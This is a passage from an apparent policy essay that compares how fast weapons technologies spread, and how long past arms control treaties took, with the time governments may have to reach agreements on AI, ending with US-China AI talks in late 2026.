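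*Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) analysed the spread of armed drones from 1994 to 2019. Up to 2010, whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference to its pursuit of armed drones. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to obtain them, which Horowitz and colleagues attribute to China's entry into the market. The passage of time or wars that made drones more attractive would not alone obviously explain why non-democracies in particular pulled ahead then.

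Demand still affects when states buy. According to Vision of Humanity's *How Drones Have Shaped the Nature of Conflict*, the number of states using drones rose from 16 in 2018 to 40 in 2023, a period that included the wars in Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. But demand has little effect without a willing supplier, as when Türkiye tried and failed to buy American Reapers.

Whether the supplier is a private company matters less. A private firm makes the Turkish TB2 drone, but state-owned companies make China's armed drones, and the Soviet and North Korean governments sold Scud missiles. Private suppliers may matter more when there are many of them, as with spyware, because a government then has to control dozens of firms that can move abroad.

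Digital technologies don't always spread quickly. Secrecy kept the sharpest satellite images from most governments long after satellites could transmit them. CRISPR plasmids spread quickly even though they are physical objects. In the civilian data, personal computers and mobile phones spread much faster than electric cars from the same year, but kidney transplants, which aren't digital, took only 14 years to spread, a quarter of the time solar power took. Low copying costs help a technology spread if someone who has it is willing to share or sell it.

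The effect of export controls is harder to judge. Nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles have spread slowly under some of the strictest controls, but they are also among the hardest technologies to make. Satellite images are a cleaner test, because the technology was decades old when the rules changed. Nearly every government could buy one-metre images within about six years of that change, so controls had probably delayed access by years. The controls lasted only while the few states with good satellites all kept their images off the market. Controls can also create business for a rival, as E-International Relations' *Kill Empowerment* argues they did for China's drone makers.

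### Technologies that did not spread

Any comparison of famous technologies could wrongly suggest that technologies now spread faster. Nuclear weapons would be famous however slowly they had spread, because they can destroy cities. Commercial spyware and armed drones became prominent partly because so many governments acquired them. A recent technology that stayed in one or two countries is easier to overlook.

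Some recent technologies have spread slowly. For years only one company, in the Netherlands, has sold the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. If the table included these machines, its newest technologies would no longer all seem to spread quickly. Advanced AI is less likely to be in the table only because it spread, since people would study it even if only one country had it.

Including chemical weapons corrects some of this bias, because they are an old technology that spread fast. The First World War gave every major power an urgent reason to copy them. Without chemical weapons, every technology in the table from before 2011 would have reached three states or fewer after ten years, and the case for acceleration would look much stronger than it is.

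Larger datasets have selection problems too. Zarzecki's *Arms Diffusion* (2002) used 14 military innovations, all of which had spread. Hariri and Wingender included an improved version of an existing weapon only if it had come into widespread use, so their data leave out improvements that few states copied. This rule could also make recent weapons seem to spread faster than they do, because slow-spreading ones may not have had time to qualify. According to RWTH Aachen University's *Military-Technical Transformation*, many studies of how military information technology spreads don't explain how they chose their cases and rely on well-documented Western countries.

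A fairer test would begin with a list of technologies chosen without regard to how far they spread. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe compiled such a list for their research on arms control. It covers every technology that states have used to arm themselves since around the industrial revolution. Measuring how long a second state took to acquire each technology, and how many states had it ten years after the first, would show how often technologies stay with one or two states and whether that has become rarer.

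## How long past arms control agreements took

States have usually taken decades to agree on limits for a new weapon, and for most of that time nobody was negotiating seriously. In the table, serious talks begin when governments start work on a text they might adopt, so speeches and failed proposals don't count.

| Agreement | First demonstration | Serious talks begin | Signed or announced | In force | Holders at that time |
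|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1945 | 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 5, or 6 with Israel |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1915 | 1969 | April 1972 | March 1975 | about 4 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1942 | about 1983 | April 1987 | at once | at least 12 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1915 | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | about 12 |
| Landmine treaty | 1862 | October 1996 | December 1997 | March 1999 | over 100 |
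| Pall Mall code on spyware | 2011, when records begin | February 2024 | April 2025 | not binding | nearly 100 buyers |

Several of the counts of how many states held each technology are rough. The biological figure comes from American officials, who said for years that four states had offensive programmes when they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The missile figure includes only states that owned Scuds. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* dates Israel's first bomb to 1967, but Hymans dates it about six years later.

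### Waiting and talking

In all six cases, states took longer to begin serious talks than to complete them. Talks on nuclear weapons began after 20 years and lasted about three. Missile talks began after about 41 years and lasted about four, biological weapons talks began after 54 and lasted about three, and chemical weapons talks began after 65 and lasted about 13. Ratification took another two to four years for the three treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

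The waits are long partly because of the dates they are counted from. Nobody had reason to negotiate export rules for missiles in 1942, when only Germany had one. Governments also tried to restrict gas much earlier, signing the Geneva Protocol ten years after the gas attack at Ypres. But several states reserved the right to retaliate in kind when they joined, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

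A fairer measure starts when governments first recognised the danger and proposed a remedy. Ireland proposed a UN resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, so by this measure the NPT took ten years, and serious talks began only after seven. For chemical weapons, the talks themselves took up more of the time. The Biological Weapons Convention committed its members in 1972 to keep negotiating on chemical weapons. A working group formed eight years later, and its talks lasted another 13 years. Inspections were a large part of the difficulty, because the Soviet Union resisted them until 1987 and chemical companies wanted to protect their trade secrets.

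Negotiators finished fastest when they left out the hardest issues. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a nuclear test ban since 1958 but could not agree on how to check for underground explosions. In July 1963 they dropped underground tests from the ban and finished the treaty in less than two weeks.

Diplomats had always discussed biological weapons together with chemical weapons until July 1969, when Britain proposed a separate treaty. The Soviet Union objected. President Nixon renounced biological weapons that November, and NTI credits his decision with changing other governments' reactions. In August 1971 the two superpowers submitted identical drafts. The UN General Assembly approved the text that December by 110 votes to none, as the lawyer Tuzmukhamedov recounts.

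The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, so other governments had to learn of the Soviet Union's secret programme from defectors, according to Wasil and colleagues. American officials counted about ten states with offensive programmes by 1989, up from four when the treaty was signed. Negotiators spent the 1990s trying to add verification, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would miss some violators and put its biotechnology industry at risk, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

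Supporters of the landmine treaty gave up on universal membership. In October 1996, Canada invited governments to return and sign a ban by the end of 1997, whether or not the major powers agreed. In December 1997, 122 states signed, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

### Supplier groups and voluntary codes

Governments can often set up a supplier group soon after a shock. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and Asterisk dates the Nuclear Suppliers Group to the same year. Its members follow voluntary export guidelines. In 1984, UN investigators confirmed that Iraq was using gas against Iran. The next year, 15 Western governments and the European Commission met to coordinate controls on chemical exports, and they became known as the Australia Group. The treaty banning chemical weapons was signed eight years later, in 1993.

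Export control groups are easier to set up than treaties because they need only the main exporters, who are often allies. Members give up some sales but keep their own weapons. Parliaments don't have to ratify anything, and nobody has to admit inspectors. Even so, the seven founders of the Missile Technology Control Regime negotiated for about four years, slightly longer than the NPT negotiators did.

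Supplier groups are weaker than treaties in ways that matter more as a technology spreads. They don't bind exporters outside the group, such as China, which has sold armed drones. Buyers have made no commitment not to go to another seller or build their own. In groups that decide by consensus, any member can also block changes. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, of which it is a member.

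Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process on spyware in London in February 2024, with companies and researchers taking part alongside governments. In Paris 14 months later, they published a voluntary code of practice for states that buy and use spyware as well as those that export it. States that support the code undertake to license exports, supervise their own agencies' use of spyware and help victims. More than 20 states supported it at first, far fewer than had bought spyware. Israel, the most important exporter, was not among them. Supporters face no inspections or penalties, and a government that uses spyware against its opposition has little reason to join.

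### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons came ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima. On 14 June 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would have a worldwide monopoly over the materials and plants needed to make a bomb. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer and other advisers had designed the scheme to rely less on inspecting national facilities, since the authority would own or run the dangerous ones. Baruch added punishments for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto.

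Under Baruch's plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Five days after Baruch presented it, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with a ban on nuclear weapons first and enforcement afterwards. Neither side changed its position over the next six months, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

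Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* interprets the Soviet counter-proposals as an attempt to deny the Americans any political gain from their nuclear monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of 1944 to 1951, finds that radical proposals like Baruch's could attract broad but tenuous support.

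Over the next decade the aim narrowed from controlling all nuclear production to stopping more states from getting weapons. In 1957 the Western powers proposed a ban on transferring nuclear weapons, except for self-defence. The Soviet Union objected to the exception and wanted to forbid stationing nuclear weapons abroad, which would have removed American ones from Europe. In 1961 the General Assembly unanimously approved an Irish resolution calling for an agreement, but serious talks did not begin for nearly four years.

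China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, made the problem more urgent. Officials feared that India and Japan would follow, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). After the test, President Johnson set up the Gilpatric Committee, whose report (January 1965) called proliferation a growing threat to American security and recommended formal multilateral agreements. The shock of the test can't fully explain this effort, since France's first test, in 1960, didn't prompt a similar one.

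The main obstacle to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was a dispute over West Germany. The United States had proposed a multilateral force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries, to give West Germany a share in nuclear decisions without its own bomb. The Soviet Union called this another form of proliferation. PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025) puts the resulting delay at almost three years. The American and Soviet governments both wanted to keep West Germany from building a bomb, so they could compromise once the United States lost interest in the fleet.

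By August 1965 the fleet was ceasing to be an issue, and the United States submitted a draft treaty. The Soviet Union submitted its own in September. The two sides still disagreed about how far the ban should restrict NATO, but they settled most of this disagreement in private talks in late 1966. The treaty would forbid nuclear states to transfer nuclear weapons or control of them, but the United States could keep weapons under its own control on its allies' territory. The United States gave the Soviet Union its interpretation in writing, and the Soviet Union did not challenge it, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

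The superpowers submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1967 but had not yet agreed on inspections. Five West European countries without nuclear weapons wanted to keep Euratom, their regional inspection system, which the Soviet Union distrusted because all its members belonged to NATO. The final text let them negotiate with the International Atomic Energy Agency as a group. Other states without nuclear weapons were promised access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers pledged to negotiate on disarmament, with no deadline. The United States and Britain also offered to open most of their civilian plants to inspectors. After seven versions, 62 countries signed the treaty on 1 July 1968.

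Baruch's plan would have ended the United States' nuclear monopoly and kept the Soviet Union from building a bomb. The NPT let both keep their arsenals and put nearly all the restrictions on other states. Coe and Vaynman, in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), argue that the superpowers colluded because new nuclear states had disrupted their alliances. In their account, most countries would comply voluntarily in return for benefits, and the superpowers could together coerce the few that resisted. In a discussion of their work on H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians and security scholars, Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fears about West Germany and to the Soviet Union's progress toward nuclear parity with the United States. The two accounts are fairly compatible, since both depend on the superpowers coming to want the same thing.

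The treaty was much weaker in 1968 than it later became. France and China did not join until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan never have. During the negotiations a State Department analyst warned that a country could legally come close to building a bomb, a condition he called "nuclear pregnancy", and then withdraw. Inspectors concentrated on the sites that governments declared, and they missed Iraq's secret programme. The agency did not adopt a protocol giving them wider access until 1997, after that failure, and the protocol applies only to states that accept it. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, published in January 2026, warns that rivalry among the United States, Russia and China is now eroding the cooperation the system was built on.

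### Which technologies states can agree on

States that share an interest in limiting a weapon don't always reach an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union both had good reasons to limit anti-satellite weapons, but they tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) attributes much of the failure to the technology itself.

An agreement needs some way to detect cheating, which is hard if the military version of a technology looks like the civilian one. Inspectors can help, but they may also learn things unrelated to the agreement, especially when armed forces and industry use the technology widely. An inspector in a drone factory may learn a great deal about a country's other aircraft and its commercial secrets, while one in a uranium plant learns little about its tanks.

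| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | best prospects (2 cases, such as long-range missiles after 1970) | agreements with limited inspections or none (16 cases, such as warships) |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | agreements with intrusive inspections (6 cases, such as nuclear technology) | a "dead zone" (5 cases, such as cyber weapons) |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on their list of 24 weapons technologies. They left out components and supporting technologies, such as computer chips and railways. Most of these would have fallen into the dead zone, and governments had rarely tried to limit them, so including them would have exaggerated the support for the theory. Vaynman and Volpe rated each technology on both dimensions using written criteria. Some technologies changed category over time, which brought the total to 29 cases. They then looked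 for agreements and failed talks, and for evidence that worries about detection or secrecy had shaped them.

The history of long-range missiles best supports the theory. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on them, but Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s only the military missiles stood in hardened silos. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and in 1972 the two countries agreed to limit their missiles. Better satellites and the approach of nuclear parity also helped, but a 1971 American intelligence estimate noted how different the military missiles and space rockets had become.

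A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to include the American Space Shuttle. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it could not verify a complete ban, and that inspections would reveal too much about other American space systems.

These records show that negotiators worried about detection and secrecy. The overall pattern is weaker evidence for the theory, because whoever rated the technologies almost certainly knew which talks had succeeded, and the ratings for missiles and satellites both change in 1970, close to the events they are meant to explain. Biological weapons are in the dead zone, yet states signed a treaty on them. Vaynman and Volpe count this in the theory's favour because the treaty has no verification. That is defensible, but it makes the theory hard to refute,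 since both a failed negotiation and a flawed treaty would fit it.

The theory also gives little information about timing, except that an agreement may have to wait until the technology changes. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. For technologies there, they suggest rules on how states use a capability instead of limits on having it. Other governments can often see an attack without inspecting laboratories, but by then it has already caused harm.

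### Agreements after a weapon had spread

States have sometimes reached arms control agreements even when many of them already had the weapon. About a dozen states had chemical weapons when the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature. In 2010 about four did, partly because of the convention.

Landmines had spread much further. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stored mines, and the number of countries producing them has fallen from over 50 to about a dozen. Mines were easier to give up than nuclear weapons because most armies could manage without them. Mines are also physical objects, so governments can destroy their stocks in front of witnesses, whereas a government that deletes its spyware can buy it again.

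States may leave arms control agreements when they feel threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, announced in 2025 that they would leave the landmine treaty, and all five had left by February 2026.

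## How much time there is for AI agreements

An agreement can limit the spread of a technology only if governments finish it before too many states have the technology. If all times run from the point where governments recognise the danger, this means

D + N + A < T(k)

D is the delay before serious talks begin, N is the length of the talks, and A is the time it takes to apply the result, including ratifying it and setting up any inspections. T(k), the agreement window, is the time until more than k states hold the capability. Here k is the largest number of holders with which an agreement can still work, so it differs between agreements.

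The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) passes this test if k is six. Ireland proposed a remedy in 1958, and the treaty came into force 12 years later. India became the seventh nuclear state in 1974, 16 years after Ireland's proposal.

### A worked example

Suppose an American company releases a model that lets people with little training break into the control systems of power grids, and governments recognise the danger the same day. Downloadable models have recently trailed the best closed ones in hacking by about four to seven months, so governments would have roughly six months to reach an agreement before a downloadable model could do the same.

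A treaty that followed the NPT's timetable would take about 12 years: seven before serious talks began, three of talks and nearly two of ratification. Even if talks began at once, the treaty would take nearly five years, or about nine times the window. A supplier group could form faster. The Australia Group first met about a year after UN investigators confirmed that Iraq was using gas, but a year is still twice the window.

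Allowing more states to hold an AI capability wouldn't extend the window for an agreement much. With nuclear weapons, raising the limit from three states to six would have moved the end of the window from 1960 to 1974. But once a company publishes an AI model's weights, almost every state can have the capability on the same day, so the window closes at the same time whether the limit is three states or a hundred.

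The answer depends much more on who has to agree.

| Who must agree | Window | Time that past agreements took |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 4 to 7 months, until a Chinese developer catches up | no international talks needed |
| United States and China, if both keep weights private | about 2 years, until a third country catches up | about 2 years for the superpowers to agree on a draft |
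| Every state that could download the model | about 6 months | 5 years (nuclear) to 17 years (chemical) from the start of serious talks |

The two-year window comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months, and that a deal with China would gain a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. This is a rough guess about countries that have no developer near the frontier today.

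Two years would barely be enough time to reach an AI agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union took two years to get from the first American draft of the NPT to identical drafts. They also took two years to produce identical drafts of a biological weapons treaty after Britain proposed one. Other countries then had to sign and ratify the treaties.

The United States and China would have those two years only if their companies stopped publishing the weights of their best models during the talks. A temporary promise to withhold weights could therefore gain more time than negotiating faster would. China would give up more, since the best open models are Chinese, but the United States would also have to restrict its own open-weight developers.

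### Limits on training and limits on misuse

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of reproducing any given model falls quickly.

About eight developers in two countries are near the frontier of AI, and no third country has kept up with them. An agreement on training frontier models would therefore need to bind only a few parties. Judging by the number of countries, such an agreement has remained possible for years.

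An agreement to keep a dangerous capability away from criminals or terrorists has to cover everyone who could run a model with that capability. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium each year. At first inspectors would only have to watch enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

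States can also agree on how they use AI, and such agreements have no fixed deadline. Governments banned chemical weapons and landmines after many states had them. But hackers and terrorist groups don't sign treaties, so states would have to promise to police their own territory. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* describes an unofficial dialogue, begun in 2019, in which American and Chinese experts have explored this kind of cooperation. The two governments share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from such groups, as the superpowers did in keeping nuclear weapons from West Germany, though neither can easily control a model that anyone can download.

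A limit on training also has a deadline, regardless of how many developers there are, because it does not remove models that already exist. Scher and colleagues point out that if one of those models could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be much more intrusive.

### Acting before the window closes

MIRI's draft agreement is one of the most detailed plans for acting early. The United States and China would lead a coalition and share control of its executive council. Members would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would also ban research aimed at more capable general AI. People could keep using existing models. The restrictions would last until researchers knew how to make superhuman AI safe, possibly for decades.

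The best argument for acting now is that nearly everything the agreement depends on gets harder with time. More countries will own large numbers of chips, and governments that come to see AI as decisive may build secret data centres. Scher and colleagues think such data centres probably don't exist yet on a large scale. They would rather stop too early than too late, because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous ability.

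They concede that neither government is worried enough to agree to this. They expect that to change once leaders understand the risk, and argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. A government that puts the risk much lower would see a halt as a very expensive precaution. States that joined the NPT gave up a weapon most of them didn't want and kept their civilian reactors, whereas the United States and China would give up the technology they are competing over.

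Warnings of this kind have also been wrong before, as when Kennedy said that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Restrictions based on a mistaken warning about AI could do more economic damage, because they would be much broader than those on nuclear technology.

The ban on research would be the hardest part to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They would use interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers to check for violations. The Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent, because the first senior scientist to defect from the secret Soviet programme did so in 1989, 17 years after Moscow signed the treaty.

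Toner also discusses a 2025 strategy by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang for deterring a race to superintelligence without waiting for a treaty. They expect states to sabotage any rival that bids for AI dominance, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected this sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction.

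Deterrence needs no ratification, so it could take effect even if there is little time. But a government can't threaten the right target unless it knows what its rival is building, and it may misjudge how close the rival is to finishing. Iran's case is evidence against using sabotage as a substitute for verification, since the strikes on its nuclear sites also ended most inspections.

### Counting chips

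Most plans for verifying an AI agreement start with chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. A government can see a data centre in a satellite image and estimate how much power it uses, but it can't tell from the image what the data centre is computing.

Under MIRI's draft, nobody could keep computing power equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would have constant physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could report what a chip was doing.

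The START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union is a precedent for continuous inspection. According to Wasil and colleagues, it allowed inspectors to stay at certain facilities around the clock and check every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. But such access can end abruptly. Russia halted inspections under a successor treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later.

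Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in their "dead zone", where military uses are hard to recognise and inspections reveal too much. Counting chips would make an agreement easier to check, since chips are physical objects, but the same chips train models and serve ordinary customers. Inspectors would also have to work in buildings that hold commercial and perhaps military secrets. The 16-chip limit would affect many more organisations than the eight leading developers. A government that ran its own copy of Kimi K3, for example, would need about 20 chips, each more powerful than an H100, so it would have to accept monitoring.

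A more serious problem is that reaching a given capability takes less computation over time, a third as much each year by the estimate Scher and colleagues use. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, four times their limit. At that rate of decline, a developer could have trained an equally good model within the limit by about April 2026, only five months after Scher and colleagues published the draft.

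The limit on unmonitored chips would also weaken. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed, in 8-bit arithmetic, need about two years for 10²⁴ calculations and about a week for 10²². If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it will fall a hundredfold in just over four years. A group with 16 hidden chips could then do in a week what would take it two years today. Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the annual fall at about sixfold, and at that rate a hundredfold fall would take about two and a half years.

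This is the main reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research. Inspectors can check the number of chips more easily than any other part of the agreement, but those checks would therefore stay useful only if the research ban, the hardest part to check, also held. A single discovery could also upset the calculation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold by itself.

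Better verification tools may come too late. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that governments have mostly improved their detection of nuclear programmes in jumps after a crisis. For example, inspectors gained wider powers after they missed Iraq's programme. AI companies have commercial reasons to improve their models constantly. The article is about AI helping states to build nuclear weapons, but agencies set up to monitor AI itself could fall behind in the same way.

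Export controls on chips are much quicker than a treaty because they don't need the other side's consent, but they are also easy to reverse. By the time of the Beijing summit in May 2026, the United States had eased controls on chips such as Nvidia's H200, as a contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* notes. The Next Web reported that the US government had cleared ten Chinese buyers, on condition that sales to China stayed below half of Nvidia's American sales and that a laboratory in the United States checked each shipment. In November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

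These changes had more to do with trade and competition than with preparing an agreement. They also give China a reason to make its own chips. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China had ordered few H200s while it built up its own industry, which he thought was probably "many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The United States can't track chips made in China through its own exporters, so a later agreement would depend more on Chinese cooperation.

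### Using the lag to prepare

Toner thinks the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability should serve as an "adaptation buffer". Governments and companies would know what attackers would soon be able to do, and could use that time to repair software, help hospitals and power companies defend themselves, stockpile protective equipment and screen DNA orders. Trying to keep such capabilities out of the wrong hands indefinitely would, in Toner's view, be ineffective and oppressive.

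This approach doesn't require every government to agree, so a city or a software company can start on its own. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that controlling which systems exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Toner's plan still includes modest controls, because delaying an open release by some months lengthens the buffer. Better forecasting would also lengthen it by letting defenders start before the capability exists.

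Defences can take longer to put in place than the buffer lasts. The American rules on DNA screening, for example, take full effect only in October 2027, three and a half years after the first framework, and they still don't cover private buyers.

Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices create known pathogens. The laboratory trial that summer found little benefit to novices, so the need for practical skill may have given governments more time than the lag between models suggests. This protection is weaker against hacking, because an attacker can test an idea on a computer immediately. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short and doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several threats arrive within a few years. The essay leaves out the risk that AI systems escape human control, and Toner has less faith in adaptation to that risk.

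### Slow adoption

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products that use it, their early adoption, and the slower adaptation of people and organisations. A model that does well in tests may be far from a useful product. If this view is right, the months between an American model and its Chinese or downloadable equivalent are a poor guide to how soon either will matter.

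Armed forces can take years to adopt a technology they already have access to. The American military still faces serious obstacles in adopting autonomous drones, 25 years after it armed the Predator. States may therefore have years to agree on rules for AI in command systems or on the battlefield, even if they all have access to good models.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that a gradual start doesn't show AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Past adoption rates are weak evidence about systems that could do much of the work of adoption themselves.

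The argument that adoption will be slow also gives little reassurance about misuse. Its two proponents, Kapoor and Narayanan, accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, where they write that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational change to cause harm. Much like Toner, they put their hopes in stronger defences. Automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years and are free to download, and defenders, who had better access to their own systems, gained a great deal from them.

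They oppose broad restrictions on models partly because AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. They argue that if controls gain at most a few months, governments will have to keep tightening them, from open models to paid access and perhaps to the movement of researchers. A single cheaper training method could still defeat all these controls. But they also describe the American government as bad at the ordinary legislating, funding and coordinating that resilience requires. Little of that work has happened so far, and a strategy that depends on it could fail for the same reason.

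### Where talks stand in late 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI, but neither has announced work on a treaty to limit what developers may build. By the standard applied to past agreements, serious talks on such limits have not begun.

At the Beijing summit in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Former American officials told Chow that such talks could give Washington valuable insight into Chinese advances and weaknesses. The first session took place in September, as part of wider trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

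Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments formally established the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and the White House statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe the arrangement in almost the same words, but the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs from the summit, though the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

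The incident channel came about four months after the Beijing summit, which is within the usual lag between American and Chinese models. Governments can evidently agree that quickly when the agreement leaves out limits and inspections. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

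In November Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to test advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Shared testing methods would help prepare for an agreement, because two governments can hardly agree to limit a capability they measure differently.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he described the rule as covering "major" military actions, which is a much weaker commitment because it could let an autonomous drone choose its own targets in a small engagement. Both versions would be hard to verify, since outsiders can see a strike but not who or what decided on it.

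In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual dialogue open to all governments. Neither covers military uses or can impose rules. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons separately under a UN weapons convention since 2014, but they did not agree on a treaty in the first 11 years.

The fastest timetable so far applies to companies instead of states. It comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, four months after the signing. The accord could improve safety at most of the leading American developers, but the Chinese companies a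 few months behind them have made no such commitments.

Chips remain the main dispute between the United States and China. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes warm relations between the leaders but no settlement on AI chips or export controls. The latest American restrictions came three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. They are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
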